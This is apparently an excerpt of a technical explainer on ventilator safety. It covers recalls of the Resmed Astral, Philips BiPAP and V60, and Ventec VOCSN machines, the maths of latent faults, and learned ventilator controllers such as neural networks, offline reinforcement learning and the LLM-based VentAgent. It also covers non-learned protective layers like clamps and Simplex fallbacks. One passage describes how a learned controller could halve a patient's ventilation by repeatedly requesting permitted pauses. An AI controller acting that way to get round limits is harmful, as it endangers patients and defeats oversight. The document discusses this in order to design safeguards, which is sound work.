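A buzzer that draws a quarter of a watt for two minutes needs 30 joules. If it works from 5 volts down to 2.5 volts, a 3.2-farad capacitor can supply that energy. These are round numbers for illustration, not the Astral's. If ageing halved the capacitance, the alarm would last one minute. Ageing also raises the capacitor's internal resistance, and eventually it may not deliver enough current to sound the buzzer at all.

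Even a working alarm leaves little time to respond. An obese adult weighing 127 kg has an estimated safe apnoea time of only 2.5 to 3 minutes. The alarm sounds for two minutes, so a carer who is out of earshot for that time may return to find the machine silent and the patient in serious danger.

Ventilation can also stop while the ventilator runs normally, if the tubing comes off the patient. ISO requires an alarm of at least medium priority for this and does not let staff turn the alarm off in a mode meant for patients who depend on the machine. The alarm may still not sound if the breathing tube slips out of the windpipe but stays attached to the circuit. ISO requires manufacturers to disclose when this might happen, and gives the example of a newborn's ventilator running without the flow sensor that normally sits next to the breathing tube.

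### The bag and the person who squeezes it

A manual resuscitator is a self-inflating bag with valves that direct the gas. Squeezing it pushes gas into the patient, and releasing it draws in fresh air or oxygen. It needs no electricity, and a PEEP valve can be fitted to the outlet. In the bag-squeezing machines that AAMI's guidance covers, the bag is already connected to the patient, so if the motor fails, someone only has to lift the bag out and squeeze it by hand.

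Anaesthesia machines have a similar fallback. The trade publication 24x7 reported in 2026 that a manufacturing error could make the piston ventilator fail in some of Draeger's Atlan workstations. Manual ventilation and spontaneous breathing remained possible, and the FDA knew of no injuries as of 6 May. An anaesthetist is normally beside the patient throughout an operation, so someone is already there to take over.

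On a ward or at home, someone must hear the alarm, recognise that the machine has stopped, disconnect the patient, attach the bag and start squeezing. At 12 breaths a minute, that means 720 squeezes an hour, and the person cannot leave or look after anyone else. AAMI considered training necessary even for operators of emergency devices.

The bag can also be faulty. The FDA's 2025 recall list includes Ambu's SPUR II resuscitators with a blocked pressure gauge port, and SunMed's adult resuscitators with a wrongly assembled filter. The blocked port is a particular problem because a person squeezing the bag by hand has no other reading of the pressure reaching the lungs.

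### The Astral recalls

The Astral's supercapacitor, which powers the power-failure alarm, has led to two recalls. In the earlier one, in September 2023, Resmed warned that the part degrades over time, so the alarm might sound for less than two minutes or not at all. The other alarms, including the low-battery alarm, still worked, and the fault did not affect therapy. A patient was in danger only if the ventilator was running on its internal battery, then lost all power, and the degraded supercapacitor gave too little warning. Resmed estimated the likelihood of this at about 0.003% and had received no reports of serious adverse events.

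The recall covered 55,279 ventilators made between 2013 and 2019, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Astral 100 and Astral 150 ventilators* (2023), which lists device design as the cause. Technicians already tested the supercapacitor during servicing every two years. Resmed urged owners to keep to that schedule, and in March 2024 it asked them to return the machines within about a year for a software update.

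On 25 June 2026, Resmed sent customers another *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026) about a more serious problem. A supercapacitor in Astrals built before October 2024 may leak electrolyte, which in rare cases damages circuitry on the main board and puts the ventilator into its fail-safe state. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Resmed* (2026) identifies the charger chip as the part at risk and attributes the recall to component design or selection.

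If this happens during treatment, therapy stops and an alarm sounds at maximum volume. The screen may turn red and show "Safety System Fault". If the machine is in standby, the alarm sounds, perhaps without a message, and therapy will not start. Nobody can restart the ventilator, as the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) warned in its *National Patient Safety Alert* (2026).

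The recall covers 168,069 devices worldwide. Resmed put the rate of such shutdowns at 0.1%, or about 170 machines, which the MHRA describes as the rate over the ventilator's eight-year service life. The FDA issued an early alert on 15 July and classed the recall as Class I on 31 July. The FDA's *Ventilator Correction* says Resmed had reported five serious injuries and no deaths as of 23 June. Resmed's notice, dated two days later, lists five adverse events, only one of them serious, and says all the patients recovered. These are probably the same five cases, classified differently. Five is far fewer than 170. Most shutdowns may have affected patients who could breathe unaided for a while or had someone close by, or many may have gone unreported or not happened yet.

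Resmed did not explain in 2026 what the leaking supercapacitor powers. Its 2023 notice said the Astral's supercapacitor powers the total-power-failure alarm, and in both recalls a technician replaces the circuit board that carries it, so this is almost certainly the same part. Resmed was right in 2023 that a supercapacitor with no charge disables only the alarm. But a leak can damage nearby circuits that the ventilator needs, so a part that was almost certainly installed to warn of stopped ventilation can also cause it.

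It is less clear whether the shutdown itself was a mistake. A ventilator on mains power could in principle run without a working battery charger, so a failed charger chip need not end therapy. But the damage may have spread to circuits the machine needed to ventilate safely. Resmed said the ventilator "inadvertently" entered the fail-safe state, which suggests that the shutdown was unnecessary but does not prove it.

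The instructions to patients were the opposite of those in most recalls. The FDA told them not to stop using the ventilator, since for someone who depends on it, a 0.1% chance of failure is much safer than having no ventilator. Replacement boards were also scarce, so Resmed divided patients into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of patients | What happens to the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot tolerate five minutes without ventilation, or need it more than 20 hours a day | Inspection within 12 months |
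| 2 | Cannot breathe unaided for four hours at a stretch, or need 10 to 20 hours a day | Inspection at the next scheduled service |
| 3 | Use it intermittently and are likely to return to their usual condition if it stops | Continued use, with inspection in a later phase |

Technicians replace the board if they find leakage. A patient in the highest tier may spend most of a year on a machine that nobody has inspected, so the MHRA focused on what happens after a shutdown. On 17 August it gave healthcare providers a month to confirm that dependent patients had immediate access to a backup ventilator or other emergency arrangements. It also wanted fully dependent patients to have trained carers present at all times.

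### Alarms that stop the machine

A clearer case of false shutdown involves Philips Respironics' BiPAP A30, A40 and V30 ventilators, which have a "Ventilator Inoperative" alarm that detects internal errors and stops therapy. MedTech Dive reported when the recall began in 2024 that, according to the company, the alarm could engage incorrectly and shut the machine down, a problem affecting about 100,000 units.

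FDA's *Continuous Ventilator Correction* (2024) describes several versions of the fault. The ventilator may reboot for 5 to 10 seconds, with a blank screen and a single beep, and then resume with either the patient's settings or factory settings that no clinician chose. After three reboots within 24 hours, or sometimes with no reboot first, it stops completely and sounds an alarm.

A ten-second pause is harmless to most patients, and three in a day would do far less damage than a ventilator that stays off. The rule that stops the machine after three reboots therefore turns a minor fault into a major one. One argument for the rule is that a computer that keeps rebooting might next fail silently, whereas a shutdown with an alarm at least brings someone to the bedside. But the FDA relayed Philips's advice that a forced restart might temporarily restore the device once the patient was on another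 source of ventilation, so at least some of these machines could evidently still ventilate.

By July 2024 the FDA had 911 reports: 894 malfunctions without injury, 10 injuries and 7 deaths. MedTech Dive later updated the totals to 13 injuries and 8 deaths. Philips said its investigation of the original 17 cases of harm "could not conclusively determine causation", which is plausible for patients who were already ill but does not rule out the ventilators as a cause. Not all of these devices are for life support, though the A40 Pro can ventilate invasively, through a tube in the windpipe. In June 2025, Philips Respironics' *Updated Information for Device Distributors and Healthcare Providers* clarified that patients who need the A40 Pro for more than 8 hours a day, or who are invasively ventilated, require a different ventilator.

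FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls All V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators for Power Issue* (2022) describes an earlier fault in Philips's V60 hospital ventilators. An internal power fluctuation could reboot the backup alarm controller, which could shut down the whole ventilator, with or without an alarm. The recall covered 56,671 machines in the United States, with four injuries and one death reported by mid-April 2022. A backup alarm controller should keep working when the ventilator fails, but one power fluctuation could disable both, an example of common-cause failure.

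Philips advised hospitals to keep using the V60 but to connect it to a nurse-call system, which could raise an alarm outside the room if the ventilator's own alarm failed. It also recommended a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. The oximeter works regardless of why ventilation stopped or whether the ventilator has detected the failure. However, its warning comes late, because oxygen in the blood falls only after the patient has used up much of the reserve.

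The VOCSN, a portable ventilator from Ventec Life Systems, had two faults in 2026. One, described in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall VOCSNPro* (2026), was a damaged battery for the backup alarm. If the ventilator lost main power and had no other source, the alarm might not sound. The recall covered a single unit, which Ventec asked the customer to stop using. The FDA traced the fault to a supplier's change control, its process for checking and approving changes to parts.

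The other fault is a cable connector that can work loose from the board carrying the internal flow sensor, and losing contact with the sensor can make the ventilator reboot repeatedly. *FDA Issues Early Alert on React Health VOCSN Ventilator Reboot Risk* (2026) lists every VOCSN with a serial number of 112786 or higher as affected. By August, Ventec, which trades as React Health, had no reports of serious injuries, deaths or reboots during ventilation. Recall Atlas' *VOCSN (Japan) recall (Ventec Life Systems, Oct 2026)* (2026), which copies the FDA's records, nonetheless lists the recall as Class I in October. For critical care ventilators, ISO requires ventilation to continue after the machine loses its connection to a control or monitoring unit. A VOCSN that reboots because it cannot reach one sensor does not keep ventilating, though the clause may not strictly apply to an internal cable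 in this type of ventilator.

A safety limit can also reduce ventilation while the machine is still running. The pressure relief valve in a Percussionaire device, which adds rapid small pulses of gas to ordinary ventilation, could leak and leave the patient with too little gas, possibly without anyone realising. By September 2025, the FDA had reports of four serious injuries and no deaths. A leaking relief valve, unlike one that sticks shut, harms the patient on every breath, even if the pressure never nears the limit.

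### Faults that nobody notices

The degraded supercapacitor and the damaged VOCSN battery were latent faults. How often such a fault matters depends on how quickly the part fails and how often someone tests it.

Suppose backup batteries fail at random, and technicians test each one at a fixed interval and replace any that are dead. The chance that a battery fails during one interval is roughly the failure rate times the length of the interval. A battery that fails is, on average, dead for half of the interval before the next test finds it. Therefore:

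**chance of being dead when needed ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2**

With a failure rate of 0.1 per year, or one battery in ten:

| Time between tests | Chance that the battery is dead when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.014% |
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 2 years | 10% |
| Never, over 8 years of use | 31% |

The simple formula overstates the risk when the interval is long, because a battery can fail only once. The last row therefore uses the exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), where λ is the failure rate and T is the interval. The simple formula would have given 40% for that row.

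Power cuts affect many homes at once, so a 5% chance that a battery fails matters even if each patient rarely needs the battery. If a town has 100 patients on home ventilators with yearly battery tests, a single power cut would leave about five without ventilation at the same time, each needing someone to squeeze a bag. With monthly tests, the expected number falls to 0.4.

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for parts that wear out. A supercapacitor that degrades with age is unlikely to fail in its first year and much more likely to fail in its eighth, so a fixed two-year interval protects new machines better than old ones. A designer can shorten the interval as the part ages or have the part replaced on a schedule, before it is likely to fail.

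It also assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly check catches nine failures out of ten, and the rest stay hidden for the whole eight years. Those hidden failures occur at 0.01 per year, so they add 0.01 × 8 / 2, or 4%, to the chance that the battery is dead. The total is about 4.4%, nearly as bad as a perfect test once a year. A brief beep would prove that the Astral's buzzer works, but a thorough check has to run the alarm from the supercapacitor for two minutes to show that it can last that long. A battery that runs the ventilator for one minute may also not last for thirty. A full discharge takes the machine out of use for a while and wears the battery slightly, which is a reason not to do it every day.

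Some machines test themselves at startup. This helps with a ventilator that a patient uses only at night. A ventilator in intensive care may run for weeks without a restart, so the interval in the formula is that whole period unless the machine can also check the part while running.

A patient loses both ventilation and warning if the mains fails while the battery and the backup alarm are both dead. The chance that both are dead depends partly on when they are tested. If each has a failure rate of 0.1 per year and is tested yearly, each is dead about 5% of the time on average, and multiplying 5% by 5% suggests a 0.25% chance that both are dead. But if technicians test both on the same visit, the average chance is 0.33%, because both are most likely to be dead just before that visit. Testing them six months apart lowers it to 0.21% with the same number of tests. All three figures assume that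 nothing causes both parts to fail together.

### When should a ventilator shut itself down?

Testing cannot prevent a false shutdown, because one can occur even when no component has failed. The designer has to decide which detected faults justify stopping the ventilator. Let *p* be the chance that the patient is seriously harmed if the ventilator keeps running with the fault, and *q* the chance of equally serious harm if it stops, because nobody takes over in time. Stopping is better only if *p* is greater than *q*.

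A nurse in intensive care may be a few steps away, so *q* might be 1 in 1,000. For a paralysed patient at home whose carer is asleep, it might be 1 in 10. A fault with a *p* of 1 in 50 would justify stopping in intensive care but not at home. A ventilator such as the Astral is sold for both settings, and usually cannot detect where it is or whether anyone is near. Designers who make a ventilator always stop on such a fault are assuming that someone is close enough to help.

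Often the better design avoids the choice between stopping the ventilator and keeping it running. If only the charger has failed, the ventilator can stay on mains power and sound an alarm. If one sensor has failed, it may be able to deliver plain timed breaths using the others. Pressure limits that do not depend on the faulty electronics also help, because they reduce the harm a malfunctioning ventilator can do. This lowers *p* and makes it safer to keep the ventilator running. Designers face much the same choice with a monitor that can cut off a learned controller, if the patient still needs breaths afterwards.

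Once a ventilator has shut down for good, as a damaged Astral does, only *q* can still change. The backup equipment is cheap, but Resmed's instructions show how much preparation it requires. A spare ventilator or bag has to be within reach and working, someone has to check it regularly, and the carer needs recent enough training to use it without hesitation while the alarm sounds.

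## Where are learned controllers used in ventilation?

Researchers have tested learned ventilator controllers on artificial lungs, hospital records and simulated patients. None of the systems described below had controlled a real patient's ventilator when its developers published their results.

A learned controller can be used in either of a ventilator's two control loops. The *inner loop* moves the valves many times a second so that the airway pressure follows a chosen curve. The *outer loop* chooses the curve, changing the pressure, breathing rate, PEEP or oxygen concentration over minutes or hours as the patient's condition changes. Clinicians usually make these changes by hand.

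Mistakes in the two loops build up at different speeds. The inner loop in *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control* (Suo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), built for an artificial lung, acts about every 30 milliseconds. In the stiff lung of the earlier stuck-valve example, pressure rises by 100 cmH2O per second, so one wrong step adds 3 cmH2O and seven in a row add about 20, a rise that a pressure limit can catch. An outer loop that decides every four hours applies each decision to 4,800 breaths at 20 breaths a minute. If it sets the tidal volume too high, all of those breaths may still stay below the pressure alarm limit.

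### Controllers that engineers write

The standard inner loop is a *PID controller*, short for proportional, integral and derivative. At each step it subtracts the measured pressure from the target to get an error, then sets the valve:

**valve opening = P × error + I × sum of past errors + D × change in error**

P, I and D are fixed numbers that someone has to tune. Suppose P opens the valve by 5 percentage points for each cmH2O of error, and the target is 25 cmH2O. At a measured pressure of 5 cmH2O, the error is 20 cmH2O and the valve opens fully. At 23 cmH2O, it opens 10%. If a 10% opening is just enough to replace gas leaking from the tubing, the pressure stays 2 cmH2O below the target.

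The integral term removes this shortfall by adding up the error at every step. With I at 0.1, an error of 2 cmH2O opens the valve by another 0.2 percentage points per step. Closing the gap then takes more than 50 steps, or 1.5 seconds, which is longer than a one-second inspiration. A larger I closes the gap faster, but the accumulated sum keeps the valve open after the pressure reaches the target, so the pressure overshoots. A large P can also make the pressure swing above and below the target, because the sensor and valve respond with a delay. The derivative term damps these swings by reacting to how fast the error changes.

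The best tuning depends on the lung. With airway resistance held at 5 cmH2O per litre per second, Suo's team found that the best integral gain (I) was 0.2 for a compliance of 10 mL/cmH2O and 10 for a compliance of 20 mL/cmH2O. In a blog post about the same project, *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo and Hazan (2022) say that operators often have to retune the ventilator more than once for the same patient.

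Engineers can also write rules for slower adjustments. Hybrid modes that aim for a set volume adjust the pressure from one breath to the next. For example, if the target is 420 mL, the last breath delivered 350 mL and the compliance is 35 mL/cmH2O, the shortfall is 70 mL and the next breath needs 70/35 = 2 cmH2O more pressure.

An outer-loop rule might raise the oxygen concentration by 10 percentage points whenever blood oxygen saturation stays below 88% for five minutes, stop at 60% and call a nurse. Commercial ventilators have rule-based modes, such as Hamilton Medical's INTELLiVENT-ASV and Dräger's SmartCare/PS. Real rule sets are longer than this example, but an engineer can still read them and find the highest setting they allow.

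IEC 60601-1-10, a companion to the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, covers how manufacturers develop physiologic closed-loop controllers. ISO's criterion for these controllers depends on what a controller adjusts, regardless of whether it was trained on data. The oxygen rule above would qualify because it changes a setting in response to a physiological variable. A neural network that moved the valves to follow a clinician's pressure curve would not, but it would still have to meet the ventilator standard's other requirements, including those for software.

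### A neural network on an artificial lung

Suo's team wanted an inner loop that tracked the target pressure better than PID and worked on different lungs without retuning. Training a neural network takes far more breaths than a ventilator can deliver in a reasonable time, so the team first trained a simulator and then trained the controller inside it.

Suo and colleagues built ten copies of an open-source ventilator from Princeton University and connected them to artificial lungs. To collect data, they ran a safe PID controller and added random changes to its valve commands. The changes were largest at the start of the breath, when the lung is at rest and exploration is safer. They then trained a neural network to predict the next pressure from the last 5 to 10 pressures and valve commands. On breaths held back from training, its average error was between 0.4 and 0.9 cmH2O, depending on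 the lung setting. They reported that simulators based on physical equations had errors about ten times as large.

The learned controller adds a neural network's correction to the output of a PID controller. Because the simulator is also a neural network, the team could calculate how a small change in the controller would alter the pressure error, and adjust the controller to reduce that error. Training took fewer than 100 simulated episodes, compared with tens of thousands for two popular reinforcement learning methods. The team also restrained the size of the correction, because without this restraint the network tended to overfit the simulator and do worse on the physical lung.

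On the artificial lung, the learned controller's average pressure error was 22% lower than that of the best PID controller for the same lung setting. When one controller had to handle several lung settings, the error was up to 32% lower.

The PID controllers used for comparison may not have been the best possible. The team reports 2,400 trials per lung setting, which equals 20 values of P times 20 values of I times six target pressures. This accounts for every trial without varying D, and D is zero in all the best-performing combinations. The team also could not test the controllers in commercial ventilators because manufacturers don't let outsiders modify the machines.

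An average error also hides short peaks. A one-second inspiration has about 33 steps, so an overshoot of 10 cmH2O lasting one step adds only 0.3 cmH2O to the average. Following the target more closely helps the patient only if the target is safe. The larger breaths in the ARDS Network trial were harmful, and a more accurate inner loop would have delivered them more precisely.

The safeguards were separate from the learned controller. Separate software aborted the run if pressure or volume passed a threshold, the tubing came off, or the software lagged, and a safety valve provided a backup. A fixed program controlled every exhalation. The cut-offs were meant to protect the equipment and its operators. Aborting is fine on an artificial lung, but a patient needs the next breath, so a version for patients would need something to take over.

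The project treated its results as preliminary. Its artificial lungs represented sedated adults who made no effort to breathe. Suo and Hazan listed coughing, spontaneous breathing and ventilation through a mask as unsolved problems. Google also ran contests on Kaggle, a data science competition site, to find better ventilator simulators.

### Learning settings from hospital records

Most work on learned outer loops uses *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from existing hospital records without experimenting on patients. Researchers divide the record of each patient's stay into steps of one to four hours. Each step contains the patient's condition, the settings the clinician chose and the condition at the next step. The researchers then define a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The program learns to estimate the Q-value of each combination of settings,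 which is its total future reward, and picks the combination with the highest estimate.

Two early systems set the pattern for later ones. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, describe VentAI (2021) as recommending ventilator settings from patients' records using a table of Q-values. DeepVent (2023) used a neural network instead, trained to be cautious about unfamiliar settings. Its training rewarded survival and, along the way, improvements in a score of illness severity.

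Caution matters because the records contain no results for settings that clinicians never tried. The program has to guess their Q-values, and by picking the highest it tends to pick the guesses that are too optimistic. DeepVent used *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty during training. In its simplest form:

**penalty = log(sum of e^Q over all settings) − Q of the clinician's setting**

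Suppose there are only two settings. The clinician's setting has an estimated Q-value of 0.5 and the untried setting has one of 2, so the penalty is 1.70. If the estimate for the untried setting were 0, the penalty would be 0.47. Training reduces the penalty, so it pushes down high estimates that the records don't support.

This keeps the controller close to what clinicians did, which is safe only where their choices were safe. In records from the years when 12 mL/kg was a traditional tidal volume, that setting would have been common. Practice still varies, and *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which only about 37 to 42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation.

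Researchers can also build safety into the reward. Weng's team subtracts a penalty if the tidal volume is at least 10 mL/kg or the oxygen concentration is at least 60%, and rewards a rise in oxygen saturation only while saturation is below 95%. A tidal volume of 9 mL/kg incurs no penalty, although it is 50% larger than the 6 mL/kg that saved lives in the ARDS Network trial. Even at 10 mL/kg or more, the penalty only lowers the reward and does not prevent the controller from choosing that setting.

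### IntelliLung limits the choices

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) went further by removing some settings altogether. IntelliLung is a European project with 15 medical and technical partners, and its software recommends settings to clinicians. The team trained the software on public records of 12,572 patients from the United States and Europe, covering about 1.25 million hours of ventilation in one-hour steps. At each step, the program receives 26 measurements and chooses six settings: the mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and oxygen concentration. Driving pressure, which stretches the lungs with each breath, is the plateau pressure minus PEEP.

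Dividing each setting into ranges gave 26,880 possible combinations, but the team kept only the 1,870 (about 7%) that appeared in the records. This rules out combinations that clinicians avoid, such as a very low tidal volume with very low oxygen. Unlike a penalty, the restriction is absolute, because the program cannot select a combination outside its list.

The same list applies to every patient, though, so a combination that a clinician once used for someone with healthy lungs remains available for someone with stiff lungs. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the program may still propose unsafe settings that appear in the records, and they plan to work with clinicians to identify those settings.

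The list also contains ranges, but a ventilator needs exact numbers. The team tested the effect of converting ranges back into numbers by scoring how closely the resulting settings resembled those clinicians chose. Scores closer to zero indicate a closer resemblance. One version of the program scored −0.38 with its original settings. After its settings were converted to ranges and back, it scored −36 with the best conversion method and about −2,450 when the software picked numbers at random within each range. A restriction on ranges can therefore still allow unfamiliar combinations of settings.

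Two of the three programs that the team compared avoid this problem by choosing exact numbers from the start, but they don't use the list of 1,870 combinations. The researchers estimated from past records how much reward each program would have earned:

| Program | Estimated reward | Similarity to clinicians' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| HybridIQL (exact numbers) | −6.90 | −0.38 |
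| FactoredCQL (restricted list) | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC (exact numbers) | −3.02 | −38.13 |

(Higher is better in the middle column, and closer to zero means more similar in the last.)

All three programs appear to outperform the clinicians, but the estimated reward rises as a program's choices move further from what the records cover. There is the least evidence for those choices, so the highest estimate is also the least reliable. The team thinks clinicians are most likely to accept HybridIQL because it stays closest to their practice.

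The reward combines ventilator-free days with seven measurements that should stay in a safe range, including blood acidity, oxygen, carbon dioxide and heart rate. None of the seven measures pressure or stretch in the lungs, so the project relies on ventilator-free days to reflect lung injury, which may become apparent only long after the breaths that caused it.

### A test on simulated patients

Estimates from records can't show how a patient would have responded to different settings. Yu's team therefore tested their controller on *digital twins*, computer models that calculate how a particular patient's lungs and blood gases respond to the ventilator.

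The controller was first trained on records of 11,585 patients and nearly a million hours of pressure-controlled ventilation, divided into two-hour steps. It chooses among 13,440 combinations of PEEP, oxygen concentration, breathing rate, inspiratory pressure and the ratio of inhalation to exhalation time. The reward favours survival to 90 days, a falling severity score and a falling driving pressure.

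The training penalty is conservative Q-learning with a strength that grows exponentially with the program's estimated uncertainty about the patient, so unfamiliar settings receive a heavier penalty when that uncertainty is higher. The program measures uncertainty by how much an internal score varies over the patient's recent history, which could miss a stable patient with a rare condition. Yu and colleagues call the penalty a "safety filter", but it acts only during training. In control engineering, a safety filter checks each action while the system is running.

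The team then connected the finished controller to 98 digital twins based on data from patients at Aachen University Hospital. They counted how often it met three limits at the same time: enough oxygen in the blood, not too much carbon dioxide, and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH2O.

| Policy | Estimated reward from records | All three limits met in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| New controller | 0.87 | 48.0% |
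| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ, another cautious method | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |

DeepVent appeared to do much better than the clinicians when tested against past records, but in simulation it met the limits less often than they did. A hospital that relied on the records would have chosen the controller over its own staff despite its worse results in simulation. This matters beyond DeepVent because a review cited by Yu's team found that reinforcement learning systems for critically ill patients had all relied on tests against past records.

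The new controller came first in both tests, but not by much. With 98 simulated patients, 48.0% and 43.9% correspond to 47 and 43 patients, a difference of four. It also missed at least one limit more than half the time. Some patients may have been too ill for any settings to meet all three limits, which would also explain the clinicians' low figure. The paper describes the method as "safety-guaranteed", but these results don't support that. Tests on digital twins can also only reveal problems that the model of the body can reproduce.

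### Language models choosing the settings

*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model instead of a controller trained on records. It runs several copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each with different instructions. One copy summarises the patient's condition and another picks an overall strategy. Two more, one for oxygen and one for ventilation, each propose conservative, standard and aggressive settings. Three others assess the proposals for lung protection, oxygen supply and blood acidity, and a coordinating copy makes the final choice.

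This is far too slow for an inner loop, but VentAgent makes a decision only every 30 minutes. The team tested it on 100 virtual patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome for a simulated 24 hours each. In severe cases, the blood became dangerously acidic (pH below 7.15) at a rate of 8.0%. The rate was 28.1% when the same model was told to reason step by step and 36.6% when it was given only a few examples. VentAgent broke the tidal volume limit 1.2% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the examples-only version. The study did not compare VentAgent with clinicians.

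When the researchers removed the lung-protection reviewer, the score for lung mechanics in moderate cases fell from 564 to 341, while the oxygen score rose slightly. When they removed the oxygen reviewer instead, the reverse happened. The balance between protecting the lungs and supplying oxygen therefore depends on written instructions to a language model.

VentAgent's settings have fixed bounds, and another agent audits each stage for factual errors, contradictions and missing safety constraints. In severe cases, this audit agent intervened in 11.5% of planning outputs, and the team reports that 94.2% of these interventions succeeded. If so, about 0.7% of planning outputs in these cases had a problem that the audit detected but did not fix. These figures exclude problems the audit missed. The audit agent is a language model like the agents it checks, so a gap in medical knowledge could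 mislead all of them.

The system broke the tidal volume limit 1.2% of the time, although Hao and colleagues write that it "enforces mechanical safety unconditionally". They set stricter conditions for clinical use, saying that a clinician must stay in charge and that the ventilator needs hardware limits, such as pressure valves, that override any software command. A pressure valve would not have prevented the acidic blood, which usually results from too little ventilation.

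VentAgent can also be used to train other controllers. Smaller programs trained on its decisions scored higher in a simplified simulator than programs trained on a standard clinical protocol. These programs would need less computing power than VentAgent, but they could copy its mistakes without producing the written reasoning that helps a clinician spot them.

### What has reached patients

The closed-loop modes named earlier, which work from rules, are already on the market. The learned systems are at an earlier stage:

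| System | Time between decisions | Tested on | How the design handles safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suo and colleagues | About 30 milliseconds | Artificial lung | Separate cut-offs and a safety valve |
| Weng and colleagues | 4 hours | Past records | Penalties in the reward and in training |
| Yousuf and colleagues | 1 hour | Past records | Safe ranges in the reward, and a restricted list in one version |
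| Yu and colleagues | 2 hours | Past records, then simulated patients | Rewards for lower driving pressure and a penalty in training |
| Hao and colleagues | 30 minutes | Simulated patients | Fixed bounds and a language-model audit |

Only the inner-loop system has a separate protective layer that involves no learning. The outer-loop systems have bounds on which settings they can choose, but otherwise their safety depends mainly on training or on another learned component.

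IntelliLung had the most definite plans for clinical testing. In 2025 its developers announced a prospective study at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland, due to begin later that year. They expect the software may count as a medical device under European law. These research papers don't show what regulators have cleared by 2026, because a manufacturer can sell a ventilator with a learned component without publishing a study of it.

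Both IntelliLung and VentAgent are meant to advise clinicians, who would decide whether to follow each recommendation. A clinician can catch a bad suggestion, but Yousuf's team warns that recommendations may bias the clinician's decision. A clinician's review also does not count as a protection device as AAMI uses the term.

### Connecting an outside controller

A hospital could run a learned outer loop on equipment outside the ventilator, because ISO's 2020 standard allows critical care ventilators to have a connection through which other equipment can control them. This connection is optional, but the standard requires connections to electronic health records and to a shared alarm system.

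This connection falls under the rule that a ventilator must keep ventilating after losing contact with a control unit. The ventilator must also raise an alarm of at least medium priority, unless there are grounds for an intelligent alarm system to change or suppress it. It must stay safe if the equipment on the other end fails. The ventilator's own controller is therefore the fallback for the learned one if the computer crashes, much as in a Simplex architecture, where a simple controller takes over from a more capable but unverified one.

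This arrangement suits an outer loop. If the computer sends new settings every hour and then fails, the ventilator can keep delivering breaths with the settings it already has. Running the inner loop on an outside computer would be much harder to accommodate, because if that computer failed, the ventilator would have to take over the valves in the middle of a breath.

ISO's rule does not specify which settings the ventilator should use after the connection fails. The ventilator could keep the last settings it received, which avoids a sudden change, but these may be wrong if the patient's condition shifts or if the computer was already malfunctioning. It could instead return to settings that a clinician entered earlier, but these may be many hours out of date, and an abrupt change can also be harmful, as the rats injured by a sudden loss of PEEP suggest. A designer could have the ventilator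 hold the last settings if they are within limits chosen by the clinician, and otherwise move gradually to the clinician's settings.

The connection can also carry a command to pause ventilation, which clinicians use to take measurements or keep the chest still for an X-ray. ISO permits a pause of up to 60 seconds after a breath out, and for a timed pause the ventilator must suppress the stopped-breathing alarms that the pause would otherwise trigger. The clause limits the length of each pause but not how often outside equipment may request one. A learned controller that requested a 60-second pause every two minutes would halve the patient's ventilation without breaking the connection or exceeding the time limit. Whoever connects such a controller would need to limit the total pause time or block the command.

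## How can a non-learned layer hold a learned controller within bounds?

The simplest way to bound a learned controller is to set a fixed range for one of its commands, as a cap on total pause time does. Engineers can also pair the learned controller with a simpler one that takes over when danger is near, or adjust each command just enough to keep the patient safe. None of these methods depends on how the learned controller reaches its decisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the protective layer again each time someone changes the controller, which is useful when developers may retrain it often. The paper adds that such a layer should increase confidence in a controller but is no substitute for already having some.

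### Clamping the output

A clamp passes any command within a fixed range and replaces any command outside it with the nearest end of the range:

**output = max(lowest allowed, min(highest allowed, command))**

A hard clamp that limits inspiratory pressure to between 10 and 30 cmH2O leaves a command of 22 unchanged, reduces 45 to 30 and raises 3 to 10. A smooth clamp levels the output off gradually near each limit, which avoids an abrupt change but also slightly alters commands inside the range.

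A clamp takes one line of code and needs no model of the patient while it runs. But it acts on the command alone, and whether a command is safe usually depends on the state of the lungs. Suppose a designer wants a flow clamp that keeps the pressure at or below 40 cmH2O during a one-second inspiration from a PEEP of 5. Ignoring airway resistance, a lung with a compliance of 10 mL/cmH2O can take 350 mL before it reaches 40, so the clamp must limit flow to 350 mL per second. With the same clamp, a patient with a compliance of 50 could receive no more than 350 mL per breath, even though 500 mL would raise the pressure only to 15 cmH2O.

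A designer can avoid this by letting the range depend on the state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design for a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover got closer to one, a non-learned program capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. In one test, the rover approached a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second and stopped before reaching it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program commanded a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. They also doubled the network's outputs to imitate a cyberattack. The network had never driven that fast and the rover began to weave, but the program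 kept its speed within the caps and it reached the end of the course.

The team had to set the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor and the rover needed room to brake. The team kept the side distances short because the corridor was only about two metres wide and wider zones would have caused many false stops.

### The last moment at which a fallback still works

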